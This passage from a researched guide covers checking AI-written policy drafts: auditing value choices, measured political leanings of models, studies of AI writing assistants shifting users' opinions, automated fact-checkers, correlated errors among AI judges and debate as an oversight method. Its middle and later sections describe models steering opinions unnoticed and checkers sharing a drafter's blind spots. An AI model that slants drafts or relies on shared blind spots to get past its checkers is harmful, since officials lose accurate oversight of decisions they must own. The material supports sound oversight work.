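El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using two inspectors, because an office only has to decide whether to check again. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of a document's 30 defects, and the office's standard is to find 57%, the average for software inspections. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but the document meets the standard with either number. In their simulated inspections, Chapman's version led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting twice.

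In the example draft, the reviewers found 16 of an estimated 20 omissions, or 80%, which comfortably passes the same standard. If the true total were 46, they would have found only 35%, and the office would be wrong to stop. Because the estimate is usually too low, a high one is a good reason to bring in a third reviewer for another four hours and $240. A low one is much weaker evidence that the draft is complete, so the office should read "about four" remaining omissions as "probably at least four".

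## Checking the values and choices in a policy draft

Even complete, correct evidence about rents can't settle whom the region should help or who should pay, so the example draft's 24 recommendations need a separate check.

### Four standards and no answer key

The most concrete standard for a recommendation is the mandate. If the commission asked for a plan that costs at most $12 million a year, one that costs $20 million fails. The law is nearly as concrete, though applying it may take a lawyer. A public body's own published principles, such as a promise to put families with children first, are usually vaguer. The hardest standard to apply is whether the people affected, including those who lose by the recommendation, could accept the reasons for it. A landlord may never like a rent cap, but might accept the reasons for one that treats all landlords alike and ends after five years.

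These standards can conflict. The commissioners may want savings that would break the body's promise to families, and a lawful plan may force subtenants out without giving them any reason they could accept. Reasonable people also rank the standards differently. An official who answers to a minister may put the mandate first, while a tenants' group may object to the mandate itself.

Researchers who ask experts to rate policies run into the same difficulty. In *PolicyPad* (2025), experts rated rules for how AI should behave in their own professional fields. The researchers also asked whether each policy met three drafting standards, such as clear and precise wording, but left the answers out of their analysis because some of the experts disagreed with the standards themselves. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) used no preset criteria. Three experts ranked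 human and AI recommendations on Chinese social security without knowing which were which, each by whatever standard they chose. The rankings therefore reflect the experts' values instead of the researchers'.

### Errors and undeclared choices

A recommendation that contradicts the mandate or the law is an error. The "body literacy" requirement in Hennepin County v. HHS was probably one, since Congress had reserved most of the money for proven programmes. If the draft instead adopts one of several defensible options and presents it as the only one, the issue is a disagreement.

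A checker can usually tell an error from a choice by asking whether anyone with authority over the policy could knowingly approve the recommendation. If someone could, it is a choice, and that person should make it. Otherwise, it is an error that the drafter has to fix.

A checker who "corrects" a defensible choice replaces the model's preference with their own, and nobody with authority has made the decision. The opposite mistake is to treat a breach of the law as a difference of opinion, which may send an unlawful option to a vote. Vague principles fall between these two cases. Two officials can read a promise of "fair access to housing" in opposite ways, and the checker should then report both readings instead of picking one.

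### Auditing the recommendations

The audit has five steps:

1. List every recommendation, along with the thresholds, definitions and trade-offs inside it.
2. For each item, write down who gains, who pays and who made the choice.
3. Trace the choice to a line in the mandate, a law, a published principle or an earlier decision. If there is no such authority, write "none".
4. Write the strongest alternative in terms its supporters would recognise.
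5. Send the contested items to the people entitled to decide them.

Often nobody chose a number that appears in a policy draft, and the model produced it only because the text needed a number there.

Suppose one of the example draft's recommendations reads:

> Housing aid should be available to households with an income below 60% of the regional median.

This looks like a technical setting. Assume that the median household income is $50,000, so the line falls at $30,000, and that the region has $12 million a year to share equally among the households that qualify. With invented household counts, the draft's rule and two alternatives compare like this:

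| Rule | Households that qualify | Aid per household | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 50% of the median | 5,000 | $2,400 | Households between 50% and 60% |
| Income below 60% of the median | 8,000 | $1,500 | Households just above the line with very high rents |
| Rent above 40% of income | 6,000 | $2,000 | Poor households in cheap or overcrowded homes |

A checker can verify the household counts, but the facts in the table don't show whether it is better to give 5,000 households $2,400 or 8,000 households $1,500.

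The sentence contains other choices. A household that earns $29,900 gets $1,500 and one that earns $30,100 gets nothing, so a pay rise of $200 can leave a family $1,300 worse off. Reducing the payment as income rises would soften this but make the scheme harder to run. "Income" could mean last year's or this month's, which matters to a tenant who lost a job in March. The limit applies per household, so it is the same for a single person and a family of six.

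Measuring income is itself a choice. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) contrasts policies based on people's resources with policies based on what people can do with them. A wheelchair user who earns $31,000 may have more trouble finding a home than a non-disabled tenant who earns $28,000.

Suppose the mandate is to help "low-income tenants at risk of losing their homes". The 60% rule tests for low income but not for risk, while the rent rule mostly tests for risk. Neither clearly contradicts the mandate, so the cut-off is an undeclared choice. It would be an error if the region's housing law required the scheme to adjust for household size. The strongest alternative is probably the rent rule, whose supporters would argue that a tenant who spends half their income on rent could be evicted after missing one pay cheque. The reviewers should send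 the council the table and both arguments.

*Street-Level AI* (2025) provides some direct evidence against leaving such choices to a model. It had off-the-shelf language models rank homeless people by priority for help. The rankings had almost no correlation with official scores, and sometimes a negative one, and they were worse than those scores at predicting who received services. Official scores are imperfect measures of need too, but they reflect trade-offs that communities and politicians have argued over, while a model's ranking has not come out of any such debate.

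### Sixteen hours

The budget allows each of two reviewers 20 minutes per recommendation. For 24 recommendations, that comes to 16 hours and $960, which brings the total for the example draft to 57 hours and $3,420.

Some recommendations, such as publishing the rent statistics every year, take only five minutes to check. The income cut-off takes far more than 20 minutes, because someone has to find the household counts. If six of the 24 recommendations took each reviewer an hour, the audit would take 24 hours instead of 16. Neither figure includes the time council members spend deciding the contested items.

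The office should pick two reviewers who are likely to disagree, such as one from housing services and one from the finance department. If they disagree, they have found a contested choice, which averaging their scores would hide.

It is hard to say how often reviewers will disagree about the values and choices in a policy draft, since the closest evidence comes from other kinds of text. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of experts judged the same criticisms of scientific papers. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was.

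Part of that gap arises because the experts had three options for rating significance and only two for correctness. After correcting for chance agreement, the size of the gap depends on the measure. Kappa is about the same for both questions (0.28 and 0.31), while Gwet's AC1 is much higher for correctness (0.82) than for significance (0.44). The measures probably differ because the experts rated most criticisms correct, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports a pattern similar to the raw percentages. Its raters generally agreed more on whether a content-safety rule was clear than on whether it was relevant, and least on whether an organisation could use it.

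High expert ratings also don't show that a recommendation's values are sound. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), five policy specialists rated each of 240 AI-written recommendations on social care. Four of the five criteria were fluency, coherence, relevance to the evidence and similarity to what a human had recommended. A recommendation could score full marks on all four and still put the burden on the wrong people. In one prompt, specialists instructed the models to leave out the context and rationale, which keeps a recommendation short but removes what a reviewer needs for the third step of the audit.

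### What a model gives weight to

If a model tends to favour some outcomes over others, an auditor can look harder at the recommendations where those outcomes compete. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) measured such preferences in economic policy. GPT-4o mini played a minister or central banker and rated, from 0 to 100, whether to adopt a policy such as a tax reform. Each request included forecasts for seven outcomes, each set to "higher" or "lower". Running all 128 combinations of forecasts 100 times for each of five policies gave 64,000 ratings.

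| Forecast set to "higher" | Average change in the rating |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Inequality | −14.3 |
| Risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Public debt | −9.0 |
| Inflation | −7.1 |
| Economic growth | +2.9 |

With these weights, a policy that raises both growth and inequality scores about 11 points lower than one that raises neither. Four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rated the fiscal stimulus, and unemployment affected all four models' ratings the most. Its effect ranged from 12 points for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

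Chupilkin calls this pattern left-leaning, but the ranking depends partly on how the forecasts were written. "Higher" growth meant 2 percentage points above the baseline and "lower" meant 0.5 above it, so none of the forecasts included a recession. A bigger gap between the two might have produced a bigger effect. Many economists would also rank unemployment first without considering that a political position.

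The models are now old, so the method is more useful than the numbers. An office could test its current drafting model on four outcomes it cares about, such as rents, evictions, new building and public cost. That makes 16 combinations, and running each 100 times would probably cost a few dollars at the prices used earlier. If the model gave new building very little weight, the reviewers would know to look closely at the rent cap.

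Invented content may be a bigger problem than political lean. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on real Romanian legislation and compared their reasoning with the official explanatory statements. It found that invented content was a greater risk than any stable ideological lean, and that it varied with the task and with what the training data covered. An invented justification for the 60% cut-off would mislead the council whichever way the model leaned.

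### Whether AI drafting changes the author's view

The experiments give reasons to doubt that having an official draft with AI solves the problem, even though the official approves every sentence.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

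Few of the writers noticed the slant. When the assistant's suggestions favored the writer's own view, 10% said they were unbalanced, compared with 30% when they didn't. The researchers had made the assistant one-sided on purpose, so the experiment shows the effect a slanted tool can have but doesn't measure how slanted ordinary tools are.

To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, using replays of their sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Many writers waited for a suggestion and asked themselves whether they agreed with it, instead of working out what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Some who rejected a suggestion still wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion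 still determined their topic. The writers felt in control throughout because they could always delete the text.

Later studies used ordinary models without a planted slant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use GPT-4o mini, about half let it write much of the text. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. Light users wrote essays much like those written without AI. But participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

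A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that weakness by comparing the same essays before and after editing. Three models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models often changed the conclusion. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for such cars. The edited version dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages. This turned an argument against the cars into one about when to introduce them. An office that uses a model to polish a finished policy should therefore compare the recommendations before and after.

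The largest study is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In its main experiment, 1,501 British adults gave their views on three political questions and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time. About 10,000 readers, who did not know which version was which, rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped. They also rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative, which may be why writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases.

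Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme did not lead them to edit more, and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect. Giving the model more input did reduce the distortion. Averaged over 20 rating scales, it was 4.8 points when the model rewrote a full paragraph, compared with 10.2 when it had bullet points and 10.5 when it had only a numerical rating of the writer's agreement. An office that gives its drafting system a page of reasoned positions will probably get a draft closer to its own views than an office that provides five bullet points.

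AI made essays more neutral in one study and opinions more extreme in the other. A likely explanation is that Röttger and colleagues' models received the writer's position and stated it more forcefully, while many of the heavy users in the smaller study let the model answer an open question. If so, a policy draft could contain blunt recommendations where the request included a position and vague ones where it didn't.

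### When every office uses the same models

Human drafters have leanings too, but they don't all lean the same way. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the original meaning. Models from different companies mostly shifted the posts in the same direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The models' stated opinions only moderately predicted how they would edit (a correlation of 0.41). For example, they expressed a favourable view of atheism but still tended to edit posts against it.

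Tsirtsis and colleagues also work out what happens when people keep reading each other's AI-edited text. In their model, each person's opinion, from 0 to 1, is a mix of their starting view and what others appear to think:

new opinion = s × starting view + (1 − s) × average apparent opinion of others

Here s is stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion a little towards a fixed point p before others see it:

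apparent opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × p

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with s = 0.2, m = 0.9 and p = 0.7. A single edit moves an opinion from 0.5 to 0.52, which a checker would hardly notice. But the group's opinion settles where x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07), which gives x of about 0.56, nearly three times the shift from one edit. Nobody has tested this on government offices that exchange drafts, but the example shows why checking drafts one at a time could miss a drift they all share.

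The office's standing instructions to the AI can also introduce a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt a feature on the social network X in which its model, Grok, explains posts to readers. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line. That line was an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary", according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026). Whoever audits the example draft should see the system's instructions as well as its output.

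### Who should make the choice

Some argue that public bodies must not hand value judgements to a machine at all. The legal argument for this is most developed in the United States. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, writes that a federal agency making a rule has to explain its decision reasonably, as the HHS case showed. It also has to defend any model it relied on, answer public comments and keep an open mind on important questions. Courts have insisted that responsibility for a policy "remains with the agency rather than the computer". Ascher argues that an agency probably can't meet these duties by proofreading a language model's output, but accepts that no court has tested the argument.

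By that standard, a reasoned decision on the income cut-off would explain why it is set at 60%, deal with the households just above it that pay very high rents, and answer objections. A language model can write that explanation in seconds for any cut-off between 40% and 80%, even after the decision has been made. The text would look the same whether or not an official had weighed the options, so the office also needs a record of who considered which ones.

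Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* argues that agencies should not use a model's output where checking it would take about as much work as doing the analysis themselves. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court case, but would struggle to confirm that it fits every relevant precedent. The only proper way to check a cut-off is to weigh the options oneself, so a model could write the text around the cut-off but should not choose it. The essay leaves open whether using AI in rulemaking is compatible with democratic accountability.

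Others see AI as a way to make value choices visible. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) points out that models can search more citizens' views than a team could read, and that officials can use models to look for bias in their own interpretations. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) presents a method that compares policies on AI harms by how much harm they prevent, what experts think they would cost and how the public sees them. A search program then finds a varied set of workable options for policymakers to consider.

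A human drafter with a deadline might work out three versions of the income cut-off, while a model with access to the household data could work out 30. Ascher also suggests using models as devil's advocates, which would help with the fourth step of the audit. Another of his suggestions is to ask the same question more than once and see whether the answers vary. If five runs put the cut-off at 50%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the number clearly didn't come from the mandate. Five identical answers are less reassuring on values than on facts, because they may only reflect the model's usual leaning.

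Summarising consultation comments is harder to delegate to a model. As Ascher notes, an agency may be unable to confirm that a summary of thousands of comments is complete without rereading them all. The agency could instead test the model on an old consultation that staff have already analysed.

People's drafts can also contain unexplained choices, which is a fair point in defence of AI drafting. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reports that the average empirical economics paper makes between one and two policy recommendations. Each needs a rule for ranking policies, and the paper finds it unclear which goal the usual practice implicitly serves. Edwards and colleagues had to discard some recommendations in official care and child protection reports because the reports gave no evidence for them. A civil servant may well have copied the 60% line from the last housing policy, where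 nobody had explained it either. An office that audits only its AI drafts will miss unexplained choices in the drafts its staff write.

These views can be reconciled, because models can find options and argue for them while officials choose. But it is hard to make sure that officials actually choose. If people edit an AI-written paragraph about their own opinions only 23% of the time, an official's approval of a forty-page draft is weak evidence that the official weighed its 24 recommendations. Those experiments tested members of the public on short texts, and a housing specialist may well be less likely to accept a draft as written.

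It is still safer to settle the contested choices before drafting begins. The council could choose one of the three rules for housing aid and write it into the commission, with its reasons. The reviewers would then only have to confirm that the draft follows that rule, which takes a few minutes.

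## Using AI to check AI-written drafts

Checking the example draft has now taken 57 hours, including 30 spent comparing its 200 claims with the evidence. An office would most like to hand that comparison to a machine. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A machine check of the claims can cost less than a dollar, so price is hardly an obstacle. It is harder to determine how many errors the machine misses and how much of people's time its false alarms take up.

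### How an automated checker works

The method goes back to two programs. FActScore (2023) broke AI-written biographies into short factual claims and looked each one up in Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) used web search results instead. Both judged claims from short extracts, which works badly for research reports, as the tests in *DeepFact* showed. Newer checkers read the whole report for context and open the documents behind it. Some, such as DeepFact's own verifier, search for evidence themselves. Others start from the draft's citations. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, describe a checker of this second kind, which works in five steps:

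1. A language model goes through the report 20 sentences at a time, with the full text in view, and lists the claims. If a sentence contains several claims, the model separates them.
2. The model works out which source each claim rests on. If a claim has no citation of its own, the model looks for an earlier sentence that the claim depends on and borrows the citation from there.
3. A program opens the cited pages, cuts them into passages of about 1,000 tokens and keeps the two most relevant to the claim.
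4. A model decides whether those passages support the claim.
5. The program reports the verdicts, along with totals such as the share of claims that their sources support.

Suppose one sentence in the example draft cites the regional statistics for a fall in approvals, and the next states, without a citation, that this fall pushed up rents. The checker would borrow the first sentence's citation for the second claim, find nothing about causes in the statistics and mark the claim as unsupported. Borrowing matters because 37.5% of the checkable claims in the reports Han and colleagues examined had no citation of their own.

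If a claim has no source anywhere in the report, the checker stops at the second step, where it labels the claim as unsourced but doesn't look for evidence. *DEER* gives the example of a sentence saying that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. An office should therefore ask for the list of unsourced claims as well as the verdicts, because an invented statistic with no citation would be on that list.

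### What the checker misses and what it flags by mistake

Han and colleagues tried several settings and chose one that cost $0.95 per 1,000 claims, or 19 cents for the 200 claims in the example draft. At that setting, the checker's verdicts were correct for 77.0% of the original claims from AI-written reports and 88.5% of the claims that the researchers had falsified by reversing the meaning or changing a number.

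The original set held 82 claims that their sources supported and 5 that they did not, so a program that approved everything would have scored 94%. The checker scored 77.0%, with 67 claims right and 20 wrong. At most five of its errors were unsupported claims that it approved, so at least 15 were false alarms, meaning supported claims that it marked as unsupported. Its false alarm rate was therefore between 18% and 24%. Five unsupported claims are too few to estimate how often it misses them, but the falsified set suggests a miss rate of 11.5%. The true rate is probably higher, since a changed number is easier to spot than a slight overstatement.

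With these two rates, anyone can work out what a checker would do to a draft:

number of flags = wrong claims × (1 − miss rate) + sound claims × false alarm rate

The table applies this to the example draft, generously assuming that all 200 claims have a source the checker can open. The first row uses the 1% error rate from earlier sections and a false alarm rate of 23%.

| Wrong claims in the draft | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Wrong claims flagged | Wrong claims missed | Sound claims flagged |
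|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5% | 23% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 46 |
| 2 | 40% | 23% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 46 |
| 2 | 11.5% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 11.5% | 23% | 17.7 | 2.3 | 41 |

In the first row, only about one flag in 27 marks a real error. A reviewer who has cleared 20 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next flag without checking it. With a false alarm rate of 5%, about one flag in seven would mark a real error.

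The checker is much more useful when errors are common, as in the last row, where three in ten flags are real errors. Bad citations are more like that case, since the 2025 studies found them to be common, while rare false facts are more like the first row. If 24 of the example draft's 120 cited claims lack support, as assumed earlier, the checker would flag about 43 claims. A person could review those in 3.6 hours at five minutes each, instead of spending ten hours on all 120, which would cut the draft's total from 57 hours to about 51.

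The checker would probably miss about five of the 24 unsupported claims. The 88.5% figure alone implies about three, but it covers only the last stage of the process. When Han and colleagues tested the first stage on two reports, it found 91% of the claims that human annotators had listed. If the two stages fail independently, the checker catches about 80% of unsupported claims.

An office with one important draft should also pay for a more accurate setting. Letting the model read whole documents instead of selected passages raised its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, from 87.3 to 91.6. This setting cost $3.46 per 1,000 claims, so the improvement costs 50 cents for the example draft. DeepFact's verifier costs at least 200 times as much per claim as the cheap setting, but it searches for evidence beyond the draft's references, which the *DEER* checker never does.

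### Why a second model is not a second opinion

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second checker helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If each checker misses 11.5% of wrong claims, two independent checkers would both miss only 1.3% (0.115 × 0.115).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to judging whether a source supports a claim. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of models, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average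 was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent, equally accurate judges would almost never all be wrong together. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

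Some of these shared errors may be defensible but unpopular readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were worth only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

A common AI check is to give the work to a fresh copy of the model that produced it, as Gusev and Bernal Neira's research agents did with every result. A different model is probably a better choice, but by less than one might hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in a random setting during training, and 0.24 on average between different models. Changing the model family or the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

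Suppose two checkers each miss 11.5% of the wrong claims in the example draft, and their errors correlate at 0.391. Both then miss a given wrong claim 5.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% if their errors were independent. If the draft has 20 wrong claims, adding the second checker catches about one more of them. If the office reviews everything that either checker flags, it also has to review about 20 more false alarms. The second checker may still be worth adding, since the AI systems in Litvak's test caught many more planted errors together than the best one did alone.

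Catalini and colleagues worried that a drafter and its checker would share blind spots. Kohli compared judges with other judges, so the overlap between drafter and checker could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

### Judges that like machine-written text

An office might also ask an AI judge, a language model that scores text, which of two drafts is better. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that such judges recognise and favour their own writing. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this effect is hard to measure, because the judge's own text may actually be better.

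*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers text from its own model family with how often other judges prefer the same text. Gemma preferred its own family's text 3.8 percentage points more often than other judges did, and Llama 2.6 points more often. Qwen preferred its own family's text 2.8 points less often. These effects are small and vary in direction.

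*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that AI judges share a preference for machine-written text, with no detectable preference for their own model's. If that is right, an AI judge that compares a civil servant's draft with a model's could favour the model's, and an office can't remove this bias by buying its judge from a different company. The office can at least remove the drafter's name, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another's biases the verdict.

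### Helping people decide where to look

A tool can also suggest what to check and leave the verdict to a person. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool in *U-Lens* with 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26. Each prepared two AI-written texts, such as a short biography or a scientific explanation, for a teammate to use, and could check only five statements in each. For one text, they saw labels rating each sentence's likely support as low, medium or high. For the other, they used U-Lens, which marks particular details, ranks them by how likely they are to be wrong, explains the doubt and suggests a way to settle it.

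| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes | Yes |
| Checks spent on statements with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Correct verdicts on the statements checked | 62.5% | 72.5% | No |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 | Yes |

U-Lens helped people find statements worth checking, but the study didn't establish that it helped them judge those statements. The study also didn't measure how many errors remained in the texts. Mei and colleagues picked texts with a moderate number of errors. In a draft where only 1% of claims are wrong, many more of the checks would probably find no error.

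The test is also somewhat circular. Mei and colleagues used AI fact-checking to produce both the labels for training the ranking and the first list of errors in the test texts. A researcher then verified that list, but errors that AI fact-checkers tend to miss could be absent from both the labels and the list. The ranking also depends on signals from inside the drafting model. The researchers used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and an office that drafts with a commercial model may not have access to those signals.

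Thirteen participants said U-Lens pointed out details they would normally have taken for granted. But six worried that it broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole text. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Relying on the marks in this way is a serious drawback for a policy draft, because a tool that marks sentences can't show what the draft leaves out.

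Another approach is to slow the reader down. In an online experiment with 214 participants, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that make people stop and think before they accept an AI's plan. Each participant went through five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, they read the AI's plan and the resulting draft, rated how ready the work was, responded to a prompt and rated the work again. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

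One group of 45 people had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. A group of 50 chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A group of 59 did both, and the remaining 60 just clicked "Proceed".

People who named assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt, which is the comparison an office would care about. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who named assumptions as for people with no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing over-reliance.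 That is fair as a comparison between prompts, but the evidence that it works better than no prompt is weak.

Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance. Interviews with 12 other people were more encouraging, since the prompts led some of them to read steps they had skipped and return to the source material. An office could review the plan without using the prompts, because reading six steps takes minutes and a mistake in the plan can spoil all forty pages of the draft.

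### Judging an objection instead of the whole draft

With these tools, a person still has to work out what is wrong. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a scheme called debate, in which two AI systems instead argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI model decides who is right. A simpler version uses one AI critic. The hope is that judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole text. If a critic objects that a study cited on page 12 covers only flats, the checker can verify this by opening that study, whereas finding the same problem unaided could mean reading all 60 references.

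The largest recent test on people gives the idea some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from non-experts on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers instead, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

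Guessing would have scored 50%, so 57.6% is a modest result. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Groups did better, with scores rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's answers in a weighted vote. Each debate was at most 600 words, so nobody had to follow an argument across a long document.

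Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. AI judges did better than people in an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). On factual claims about COVID-19, people who read debates were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

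*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why AI judges vary so much. The study paired stronger models with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the results may not carry over to a housing policy, which has no test cases to run. The study also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, so an office that wants to try this can start with the cheaper version.

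*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and an invented language with help from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. They were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, which matter most to a checker. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

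The task in the second study is closer to checking a policy draft. Participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could search the web to verify them, and half of them also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. So an office shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence after searching the web as evidence that the draft is right.

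Earlier experiments on long documents used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Carro and colleagues report that short debates did not make judges more accurate in 2022, but that experiments in 2023 and 2024 had better results when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from having someone else find the evidence. A person checking the example draft is between these two cases, because they can open any of the 60 references but don't have time to read them all. Much of a critique's value to them may come from an exact quotation and a page number.

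Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. But these critiques can also describe problems that don't exist, as Elasky and colleagues point out, so every objection needs checking before anyone changes the draft.

### Accuracy, completeness and values

The evidence that AI checking helps is strongest for factual accuracy. An automated checker can narrow down which citations a person needs to read, and specialists in *DeepFact* corrected many of their own mistakes after seeing an AI verifier's evidence. In both cases, a person still has to decide which of the AI's objections are right.

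AI's usefulness for checking completeness seems to depend on someone else listing what the draft must contain. Han and colleagues had five AI judges score 45 research reports and compared the results with experts' ratings of overall quality. Without any criteria, the judges agreed with the experts about which of two reports was better 68% of the time. With a general checklist of 101 items, they agreed 76% of the time. When they also had a list of what each report had to contain, written by subject experts, they agreed 84% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time.

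This test measured overall quality, so it doesn't show that the judges found what was missing. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, even the best list-based AI method missed most of the notes with an omission. The example budget allows eight hours for finding omissions, including three for reading and marking the draft. An AI judge could mark the same list for under a dollar, but if it misses that many omissions, its marks should supplement the reviewers' marks rather than replace them.

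There is no comparable evidence for normative soundness. The studies led by Carro, Elasky and Recchia all scored judges on questions with a right answer, and there is no right answer to where to set the income cut-off for housing aid. A debate could set out the case for each of the three rules, which might help the council, but none of these studies tested whether reading one helps officials make choices they can better defend. Agreement among several AI judges wouldn't show that a recommendation is sound either, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to lean the same way. The 16 hours for auditing the 24 recommendations therefore stay in the budget.

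## How unchecked drafts get through official review

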